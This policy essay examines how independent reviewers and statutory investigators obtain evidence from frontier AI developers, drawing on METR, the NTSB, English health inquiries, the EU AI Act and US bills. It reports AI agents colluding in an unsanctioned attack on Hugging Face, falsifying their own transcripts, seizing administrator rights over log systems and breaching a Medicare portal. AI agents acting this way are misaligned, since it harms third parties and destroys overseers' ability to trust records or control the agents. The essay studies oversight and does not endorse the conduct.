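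Rotation is meant to prevent capture, in which an evaluator gradually adopts the organisation's view of things, even without being bribed. An evaluator who shares an office and a canteen with Anthropic's staff may start to find their explanations convincing because she likes the people giving them, or soften a criticism because she will see the person it concerns the next morning. METR has acknowledged that its relationships with companies shaped the pilot, even though its staff weren't yet working among the people they were assessing.

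One of Anthropic's security measures, which separates the embedded team from the rest of METR, could add to this risk. Even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's work. This reduces leaks, but it also keeps out the colleagues most likely to ask why a finding has become milder. METR could let one senior person outside the team, with no role in day-to-day dealings with Anthropic, read the team's drafts and evidence. So far, METR's public disagreements with Anthropic show no sign of capture, though most date from before the team moved in.

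The largest difference from bank supervision is that Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR without legal penalty, whereas a bank can't send its examiners home because it dislikes their questions. Anthropic's reputation would suffer, because it announced the scheme publicly and people would notice if the evaluators left. That is an improvement on the pilot, where a company could have dropped out unseen. But a company that is about to be criticised for something worse may consider that damage small.

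The evaluators could also lose their evidence if they lost access. They work on Anthropic's laptops and systems, so if the company closed their accounts, they might leave with little more than what they remembered. An agreement made in advance can reduce this risk while leaving the company free to end the review. It could require a notice period of, say, 60 days, during which access continues, and let METR publish what it has found by then and the reason Anthropic gave for ending the review. A trusted third party could hold a sealed copy of the team's working papers, updated each month.

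## Investigating with legal powers to compel evidence

A developer that withholds evidence from a statutory review body risks a penalty or a court order, whereas it can end its arrangement with METR without breaking any law. How much legal powers help reviewers depends on which ones the law grants, because a gap in one power can make the others nearly useless.

### The powers and what each one prevents

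| Power | What it prevents | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Order to preserve records | The company deletes logs or retires a model before anyone has examined it | Recover anything lost before the order |
| Order to produce records | The company shows only the test runs that suit it | Reveal a record that nobody thinks to ask for |
| Summons to testify under oath | The people with the most to explain stay away | Make a witness remember, or volunteer anything |
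| Entry and inspection | The company describes its systems as designed, not as they run | Help an inspector who doesn't understand the systems |
| Penalties for refusal and false statements | Refusing costs less than complying | Deter a rich company if the fine is small |
| Protection of witnesses | Staff keep quiet for fear of dismissal or prosecution | Stop colleagues from guessing who spoke |
| Right or duty to publish | A company or a minister buries the findings | Remove the need to keep some details secret |

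A preservation order has to come first. Many companies delete logs automatically after a few weeks, so evidence can disappear without anyone meaning to destroy it.

Orders to produce records can also apply to companies other than the developer. An agreement with a developer gives a reviewer no right to the logs of its cloud provider or of a business that its model attacked. Those logs are valuable because a reviewer can compare them with the developer's account.

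Penalties for ignoring an order to give evidence vary widely. Under the UK's Inquiries Act 2005, a witness who ignores an inquiry's order can go to prison, but the maximum fine is £1,000, which is trivial for a large company. The inquiry can also ask the High Court to enforce its order, and defying the court can lead to a much larger fine.

### Finding facts without assigning blame

Suppose an engineer left an internet connection open during a hacking test. If the investigator can fine her employer or recommend her dismissal, the engineer will probably say as little as her lawyer allows. The investigator may never learn that the setup instructions were wrong, and another engineer will make the same mistake.

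Many safety investigators have no power to punish, and the law limits how others can use what witnesses tell the investigators. Police, regulators and victims have to build their own cases. The limits usually protect witness statements and the investigator's conclusions but not the underlying facts, so a court can still obtain evidence such as server logs from the company.

Under this arrangement, someone harmed by an AI system may be unable to use the best account of what went wrong to win compensation. The arrangement also works only if another body, such as a regulator or court, can assign blame. Otherwise, a company gets the protection without facing any consequences.

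### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. An airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and records. Federal law lets NTSB investigators enter the site, inspect records, test parts and subpoena witnesses. They can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and lying to them is a crime.

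The board publishes its findings and makes recommendations. It can't ground an aircraft or order a manufacturer to change a design. The transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department, but may refuse them.

The NTSB doesn't employ enough specialists to understand every aircraft, so it uses a party system. It invites organisations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to lend technical staff, who work under its investigators. Lawyers, insurers and people seeking compensation can't take part. The parties help establish the facts and can propose findings, but the board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause.

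The party system creates a conflict of interest, because a manufacturer that lends its engineers may also face lawsuits over the accident. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999) warned about this conflict and recommended that the board make more use of independent experts. The board's main protection is its control over who takes part, as it showed after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024.

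Boeing was a party to that investigation. In March, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had not supplied the names of the 25 people on the team that handled such panels, and the company then supplied them. In June, Boeing gave journalists non-public details of the investigation. The board cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering, but kept its own right to Boeing's evidence and said it would subpoena any records it needed.

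Even with legal powers, investigators couldn't get all the evidence they sought. Boeing found no record of who had removed and refitted the panel, and it had recorded over the security video. Homendy worried that public attention to individual workers would discourage them from talking, and told her staff to protect their identities. In June 2025 the board found, without publicly naming the workers, that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight.

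Federal law bars the use of any part of the board's report in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, using their own experts and the investigators' separate factual reports. The board must let the FBI lead the investigation if the attorney general finds signs that someone caused the accident deliberately.

An AI version of the NTSB would need developers to have a strong duty to report incidents. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a developer may be the only one to know that its model broke into a computer. The agency would also need to act before any harm occurs. The NTSB normally starts investigating after an accident, whereas someone judging a dangerous-capability evaluation needs the test logs and scoring code before the company releases the model.

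### The Essex inquiry before and after it gained powers

No AI review body has yet gone from relying on consent to compelling evidence, so the closest comparisons come from English health care. In 2021 the government set up an inquiry into deaths among mental health patients in Essex, but the inquiry had no power to compel evidence. According to the Basildon Standard's *Essex mental health inquiry relaunched statutory powers*, it covered people who died on a ward, or within three months of leaving one, between 2000 and 2020.

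In January 2023 the inquiry's chair, the psychiatrist Geraldine Strathdee, said that it had written to more than 14,000 current and former employees and that 11 had agreed to attend an evidence session (*Open letter from Dr Geraldine Strathdee*, 2023). Fewer than one in a thousand had agreed, even though she had reminded staff that their professional codes required them to cooperate.

This figure probably makes the refusals look worse than they were. Hodge Jones and Allen's *HJA Opening Statement* (2024) notes that the local health trust had no current email address for about 6,500 former employees and did not post letters to them. Many of those who did hear from the inquiry may have had nothing to tell it. The response from staff involved in the deaths under investigation is a better measure. When the inquiry wrote directly to some of them, one in four agreed to give evidence.

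The trust's records were incomplete too. By March 2022 it had given the inquiry details of about 1,500 deaths, but in December it raised the number to nearly 2,000. Strathdee complained that the correction had come two years after the government announced the inquiry.

The health secretary asked the inquiry's chair to try harder to persuade staff to give evidence before he changed the inquiry's status. She did, and more came forward. But in March the Essex Mental Health Independent Inquiry (2023) told him that 75% of them were senior managers and that 75% did not work directly with patients. Fewer than 30% of the staff it considered essential witnesses had agreed to attend.

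A response rate of 30% can leave an investigation almost never able to check one person's account against everyone else's. Suppose that four members of staff were closely involved in each death, and that each independently has a 30% chance of agreeing to talk. The inquiry would hear from at least one of them in 76% of cases (1 − 0.7⁴), but from all four in fewer than 1% (0.3⁴).

The inquiry became statutory on 28 June 2023, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Updates*. This meant its chair could order people to attend and organisations to hand over documents. Kate Lampard, after whom the inquiry is now named, took over as chair in September, consulted on new terms of reference in November, and began hearings a year after her appointment.

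The Essex inquiry is better evidence that relying on volunteers failed than that compulsion worked. A summons can bring a nurse to a hearing, but it is hard to measure how much more she says there than she would have said voluntarily. The inquiry's chair and terms of reference changed as well as its powers, so any improvement may not be due to the powers alone. Still, the original chair had spent months trying to persuade people to give evidence, and those who responded were mostly not the people the inquiry needed to hear from. An external reviewer at an AI company who relies on volunteers could have the same problem if managers talk to her but the engineers who ran the tests don't.

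### England's health safety investigator

England's health safety investigator also gained legal powers in 2023, but used a different method. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch began work in 2017 under a chief investigator who had run the UK's air accident investigations. It studied safety problems across the health service, such as how a certain kind of surgical error happens, without assigning blame, and it relied on hospitals and staff to cooperate.

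On 1 October 2023, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body under the Health and Care Act 2022. Its investigators could now enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions. Obstructing them or knowingly giving them false information became an offence.

The Act also gave legal force to what the organisation called a safe space. Previously, investigators could promise a nurse confidentiality but had little protection if a court ordered them to disclose her words. The Act made disclosing such material generally illegal. The main exceptions included a serious and continuing danger to patients, and a High Court order. In general, nobody could use the investigator's reports to decide civil or criminal liability, or in professional regulators' disciplinary cases.

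This comparison is weaker evidence than Essex about the need for compulsion. The earlier body had published dozens of national reports, so hospitals evidently cooperated enough for that work. Its output before and after it gained its powers is also hard to compare, because it handed its large programme of maternity investigations to another organisation on the same day.

Witnesses' fears may explain the difference from Essex. Nurses there were asked about particular patients whose families wanted someone held responsible, while the safety investigator mostly asked how a system had failed. An AI reviewer studying how companies elicit dangerous capabilities might therefore get honest answers without a summons, but she would be more likely to need one if she asked who ignored a warning before a particular release.

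### What METR and Redwood saw of the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI agents under control, relied entirely on consent in the best-documented outside investigation of an AI incident so far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged messages during a hacking test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

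OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July. Three people spent six days at its offices over three visits, spoke to nine researchers in some depth, and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The agreement limited them to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added.

| Subject | What the investigators got | What they couldn't check | Power that would have helped |
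|---|---|---|---|
| The main model | Transcripts of what it did | How it would behave in other situations, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it | An order to make it available for supervised tests |
| OpenAI's systems | Data that they requested and OpenAI supplied | The underlying records, which they couldn't open themselves | Entry and inspection |
| Other periods | 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems | The right to set the scope |
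| Safeguards | Nothing, because the subject was out of scope | Whether the safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs were adequate | Orders to produce records, and sworn testimony |
| Publication | Control of their conclusions | Non-public facts that OpenAI removed from the text | A right to publish |

The investigators found a good way to test whether they had the full record. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, selected with a keyword search. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had exchanged and checked whether the senders appeared in those transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the senders of only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

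OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, selected with a simpler search. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and identified a likely author for another six. Only one message was left without even a likely author, so the missing share is unlikely to be above about 5%. The larger set also showed that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which the investigators had missed.

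This worked because OpenAI was willing to help. On 3 August the investigators had proposed collecting a wider set of data, but OpenAI had chosen to continue with the data already collected, saying that the rest would take substantial time to assemble. It changed course after the investigators reported the gap. If it hadn't, they could have published their doubts but not compelled OpenAI to provide the data. A statutory investigator could have run the same check and then ordered OpenAI to fill the gap.

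No legal power would have removed every doubt about the records. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the agents' message board, some agents had gained administrator rights over the systems that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out. An investigator's preservation order would have arrived too late, since nobody outside knew what was happening. Only logs that the agents couldn't reach would have settled the matter.

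The investigation also didn't confirm OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as METR and Redwood's 91-page report. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and that METR and Redwood assessed the model's behaviour. METR had not checked OpenAI's explanation of why its safeguards failed, though a reader could easily conclude from this description that it had.

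METR has since asked for more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence, and suggested that legislation should require both above a certain severity. Limiting the legal requirement to severe incidents seems sensible. METR got a great deal by consent in four weeks, but OpenAI chose which questions about its own failure an outsider could investigate.

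### What Australia learned about the Medicare breach

Australia's experience shows what politicians can find out when a foreign developer's model attacks a government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August.

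OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity officials took nine days to find out. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

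A parliamentary committee on AI already existed. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed its creation on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email. Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook* describes a broad policy remit that included the adequacy of existing laws and control over data, so the committee was not designed to investigate a break-in.

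*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to appear and that OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Parliamentary committees in Australia can normally summon witnesses, but a summons is harder to enforce against someone in California.

On 6 October the committee obtained an apology and some admissions. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed its warning because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

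Kwon also said that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites, and Anthropic's representative told the committee that his company had looked for similar cases and found none. Both statements may be true, but neither Information Age nor The Straits Times reports that the committee examined agents' logs or the companies' search methods. At the time, OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, far too much for a committee to check by questioning an executive.

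The most detailed documents came from the Australian government. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They showed that the warning had moved slowly through the government and that officials had worried OpenAI might announce the breach first. Parliament could get documents from a minister much more easily than from an overseas company.

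The public learned less from a separate government review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says that the government released and accepted 18 recommendations in November but withheld the review's findings. Services Australia, which had initially overlooked the warning email, helped carry out the review. The agency had knowledge that the reviewers needed, but under a system like the NTSB's it would have been a party to the investigation and would not have helped write the conclusions.

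The committee seems to have recognised how little it could verify. Six days after the hearing, it advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee's final report asked for evaluators with "employee-like access". These recommendations gave nobody a right to evidence until parliament turned them into law.

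### Five objections to compulsion

Statutory investigations can be slow. The Essex inquiry held its first hearings more than 14 months after gaining its new powers, and its chair was still writing to bereaved families in April 2026. The NTSB took about 17 months to finish the Boeing case. In that time, an AI company might replace the model under investigation several times. By contrast, METR and Redwood published four weeks after reaching their agreement.

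But part of the delay in Essex came from trying consent first. About two and a half years passed between the announcement of the inquiry and its conversion to a statutory one. The NTSB also releases some information before an investigation ends, and it published preliminary facts about the Boeing accident within five weeks. An AI investigator could order the company to preserve its records on the first day, publish the basic facts within a month and determine the causes later. If the evidence concerns a model awaiting release, she would need a much shorter deadline.

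Compulsion can also make witnesses defensive. People who receive a summons usually hire a lawyer, and they may have a right not to incriminate themselves. In early 2020 the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London paused its hearings for about a month while witnesses sought an assurance about prosecution. The hearings resumed after the attorney general promised not to use their spoken evidence against them. Similar limits could encourage AI companies to report incidents. According to Piper Alderman, the Australian committee recommended barring regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies must report to certain authorities, though regulators could still investigate independently.

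This protection should cover honest mistakes but not deliberate lies. It should also be stronger for employees than for their employer, because a frightened engineer may withhold evidence that the company's managers have never seen.

The shortage of technical staff is harder to solve, because a legal power is little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask for. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, wrote that it was disappointing the Australian committee hadn't asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that a senator on the committee responded by demanding to know why Walsh hadn't supplied such questions beforehand. Both had a point, because a committee needs advisers before a witness arrives and has to arrange for them.

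METR's investigators needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data, and a government team would need similar help. Under the party system, the team could borrow engineers from the developer. It could check their work by tracing random records, as METR did.

METR and Redwood had more material than they could read, so they had to leave much of their analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the unsanctioned activity. The agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators couldn't be sure that the agents hadn't misled them. The work used about $400,000 of free credits in six days. A public body would need money for this, and preferably a different model that it could run on its own machines, so that it didn't have to send one company's secrets to another.

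Leaks are also a reasonable worry, because a body that can demand records from every developer could end up holding all their secrets in one place. Government agencies don't always keep documents private. For example, OpenAI's email about the weakness in the Medicare portal later reached ABC News. The body can reduce the danger by reading most material on the company's premises and copying only what its findings depend on. US law also gives the NTSB a workable rule for trade secrets. The board can publish information related to them to protect health and safety, but it normally has to let the company comment before it decides.

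Political control may be the most serious objection, since a law that reduces a developer's influence can give a minister influence instead. Under the Inquiries Act, a British minister sets an inquiry's terms of reference and can end it early. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed NTSB member Alvin Brown before his term had ended, and Brown sued. In July 2025, a review for the British government recommended moving the health safety investigator into the health care regulator, which can punish hospitals. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no basis in statute, and the government was able to remove its members with a memo.

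Legislation can make interference with an investigative body harder and more visible. It can let the body choose its own cases, give its members fixed terms and guarantee its budget for several years. It can also require the body to publish its findings by a set date and mark anything it withholds. In Australia, a similar duty would have obliged the government to release its review's findings along with the 18 recommendations.

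## What AI laws let reviewers demand

Of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, only the EU has an AI law in force that lets a public body demand access to a model to evaluate it. American states have mostly required developers to publish documents, though bills in Congress would go further. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on agreements with companies for access.

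These laws give a right to evidence only to public bodies, the experts they appoint, and auditors whom developers must hire.

| Law or arrangement | Who can demand evidence | What they can demand | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, source code and the model, up to its weights and the access an employee has | When documents don't settle whether a company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk | In force |
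| US: Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission | Documents, written answers and testimony | Mainly when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices | In force, but not specific to AI |
| US: FRONTIER Act, audits | An auditor the developer hires | What she needs to check that the developer follows its own safety framework | Every year | Bill |
| US: FRONTIER Act, verification | A licensed verifier the developer hires | What it needs to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate | Continuously | Bill |
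| US: Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy | Code, training data and weights | Before release | Bill |
| Illinois: SB 315 | An independent auditor | Evidence that the developer follows its own safeguards | Every year from 2028 | Law, but no audits are due yet |
| California: SB 53 | No auditor | The developer publishes its framework and reports incidents | – | In force |
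| New York: RAISE Act | No auditor | The developer makes safety disclosures and reports incidents | – | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| UK: AISI | Nobody | What companies agree to provide | – | No statute |

### The European Commission's power to open a model

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and sets heavier duties for those it classes as posing systemic risk. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce these duties, through its AI Office. A national regulator that wants a model examined has to ask the Commission.

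The Commission usually has to start with documents. Article 91 lets it order a company to hand over technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. That could include an index of test runs, a scoring program or a sample of marked answers.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes the AI Office's stronger power, which is to evaluate the model itself. The Office can do this if the documents were not enough to show whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access.

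The AI Office can test a model for compliance only if the company's documents are insufficient. If nobody knows that the company's scoring program is faulty, the documents will look complete, and the AI Office may conclude that it has no grounds for testing. It could still investigate a systemic risk, but it would need a reason to pick this model over others.

In July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules on access. Where an evaluation calls for it, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand:

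- access through an API;
- the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that runs the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during use;
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

Unlike Anthropic's agreement with METR, the EU rules make no exception for model architecture, though the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

The rules also address less obvious ways of weakening a review. The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes for access, so a company couldn't limit evaluators to 36 runs when they need 300. It can also order the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are looking for. The Commission would then be wise to keep its own logs in case of a leak.

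Employee-level access doesn't include a right to question employees. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission summon an engineer and ask why she abandoned a test. The Commission can ask the company in writing, but the company decides who drafts the answer.

The Act is also poorly suited to checking a model before release, because it generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if an apparent breach creates an urgent risk of serious damage. But it would first need evidence of the breach, which may be inside the company.

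### Experts, alerts and fines in the EU

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. To judge their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and SecureBio all worked with developers in 2026, so the Commission would have to examine those ties before using the most experienced reviewers. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This is sensible because METR's unpaid access agreements, for example, probably create less pressure than a large fee would.

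A company can object to an expert, with reasons, but the Commission decides. This gives the company much less control than OpenAI has in the many cases where it has the right to approve the members of its assessors' teams.

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model may pose a specific risk across the EU. The panel can't demand evidence from a company, but it can ask the Commission to do so. The Commission may start an evaluation after an alert but doesn't have to. If a developer denies a reviewer access, the reviewer could still send evidence to the panel, which might then issue an alert.

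PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Refusing access to a model or giving the Commission misleading information can lead to such a fine. The recitals that SpringLex (2024) reproduces also mention restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

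The Commission has five years after a violation to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, normally up to ten years in total. If a company gives the Commission false test records in 2027 and someone discovers this in 2031, the Commission can still fine the company.

The access rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission sent information requests that month, but it doesn't appear to have published the results of any evaluation. The rules don't require publication, so outsiders may learn little even from a thorough evaluation. It is also unclear how a company would respond to a demand for its model weights.

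### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice partly fills the gap before release. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests, and to give these evaluators appropriate access, information and time. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

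A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

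Both exceptions are reasonable, but a company could misuse them. If it offered evaluators only two weeks, little computing power and a strict contract, it might truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted. The comparison with an earlier model also relies heavily on the company's own tests. A scoring program that marks both models too low could make a more dangerous model look as safe as its predecessor.

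An evaluator can't enforce the Code herself. If a company gives her only five days for an evaluation, she can complain to the AI Office, which decides whether the company has met its legal duties.

### What US federal bodies can demand now

No US federal AI law in force gives anyone a right to test a frontier model before its release. CAISI, the government's evaluator, tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. A company could end its agreement with CAISI, or withdraw from the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, without breaking any statute.

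The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to file written reports. It can also demand documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC's inquiry into AI developers became public in September 2026.

These powers could help the FTC find out whether a developer misled the public about its safety tests. If a company advertised a favourable outside review and hid two unfavourable ones, the FTC could demand all three, and it wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. But consumer protection law doesn't set a limit on biological or cyber capability, and the FTC usually can't act until a company has made a misleading claim.

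Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats will control that power in both chambers from 3 January 2027. A committee could use it to demand an unredacted report like METR's on Anthropic.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of review

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would require outside reviews of large AI developers. It would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their duties would increase with their size over the previous 36 months.

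| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Reviewer | An independent auditor | An auditor, plus a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce |
| Main question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
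| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months for the verifier's reports |
| Access | Materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The same for the verifier's assessment |
| Security conditions | The company can require on-site reading and restrict notes and copies | Conditions must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |
| Limits on access | The report describes the kind of information the auditor reviewed | The report must describe any material limit |

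*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, estimates that about five companies belong to the top tier.

Auditors and verifiers would both be able to interview staff and read unredacted records. But even when a developer must undergo an audit, the auditor can see only what is reasonably necessary to answer the question the law requires her to answer, so she is entitled to less access when that question is narrow.

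Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model on laboratory protocols and add safeguards if the score reaches 60. The company runs the test, records a score of 35 and adds no safeguards. An auditor reads the framework, the test report and the release decision, and correctly finds that the company followed its procedure. If she asks for the scoring code, the company can argue that she doesn't need it. Verifiers have a much stronger claim to the code, because they can't judge whether the company monitors risk adequately without knowing whether the scores are right.

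An audit of this kind also depends on what the company promised. If the framework had committed the company to checking the scoring program every three months, the auditor would have needed evidence of those checks. A company can therefore make its audits easier by promising less. The bill limits this by having the Department of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks, so those requirements matter as much to reviewers as the access clause.

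Neither an auditor nor a verifier could force a company to open a file. The verifier could refer a refusal to the US attorney general, who could sue for an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opt in could sue too. The US attorney general could also sue if a company denied an auditor access, but the bill gives auditors no procedure for referring refusals.

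A company with annual revenue of $40 billion earns $1 million about every 13 minutes. At a penalty of $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last 1,200 days to cost that company as much as the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. Several violations could run at once, but the injunction would probably worry a large company more than the penalties.

### Choosing verifiers and acting on their findings

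Developers would choose their own auditors and verifiers and, in practice, pay them. The bill bans financial interests between a developer and its auditor, as well as audit fees that depend on the result. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry to get a licence. They can lose it if a model they verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The risk of losing the licence gives verifiers a reason to criticise a developer even though the developer pays them.

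The opinion article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, argues that a shortage of qualified verifiers could shut out competitors much as a ban would, though it accepts that small companies wouldn't need a verifier. The danger seems smaller than the article suggests, because the duty would start at least a year after the department licensed the first verifier with room for a client. Developers could also release a model without waiting for a favourable assessment.

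That freedom is a weakness if the verifier finds a serious fault. As introduced, the bill gives the developer 14 days to describe how it will carry out the verifier's recommendations, but sets no specific penalty for doing too little. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, but only if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Such orders would last 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

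The reviews would take time to begin. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the department would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules, and companies that already qualified as large would have until March 2028 to hire an auditor. Verification would probably start later still. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many duties the bill gives to a single new official and criticises how little the bill does to set up an office to carry them out.

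Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act when it was introduced on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

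Trahan is already rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that her revisions would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That would fix the bill's most serious weakness. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

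### Bills for testing by the government

Other proposals would have the government do the reviewing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced models would have to give the department any code, training data and weights it needed, and could not release a model without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

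Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill explicitly lists weights and training data, so a developer has less room to argue about what a reviewer may see. Under the bill, one department could also end up holding several companies' weights, unless it tested the models on the companies' own machines.

According to amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer doesn't consider outside audits sufficient by themselves, and he too would require the government to review the most capable models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a separate Gottheimer proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, as directing a federal standards agency to write standards for the secure use of AI agents. Those standards might prevent some accidents, but they wouldn't give reviewers a right to evidence.

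Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would have high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities before release. Isolation could make hacking tests safer for outsiders but less realistic. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any new AI law uncertain.

### State laws on disclosure and audits

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). This requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but it does not give outsiders the right to test a developer's models or read its records.

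Publishing a framework still has legal consequences, because a developer that then violates it is breaking the law. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but may struggle to detect one because a company's public documents rarely show that it skipped a test. An employee who reports the skipped test may be the best source, so the whistleblower protections are very important.

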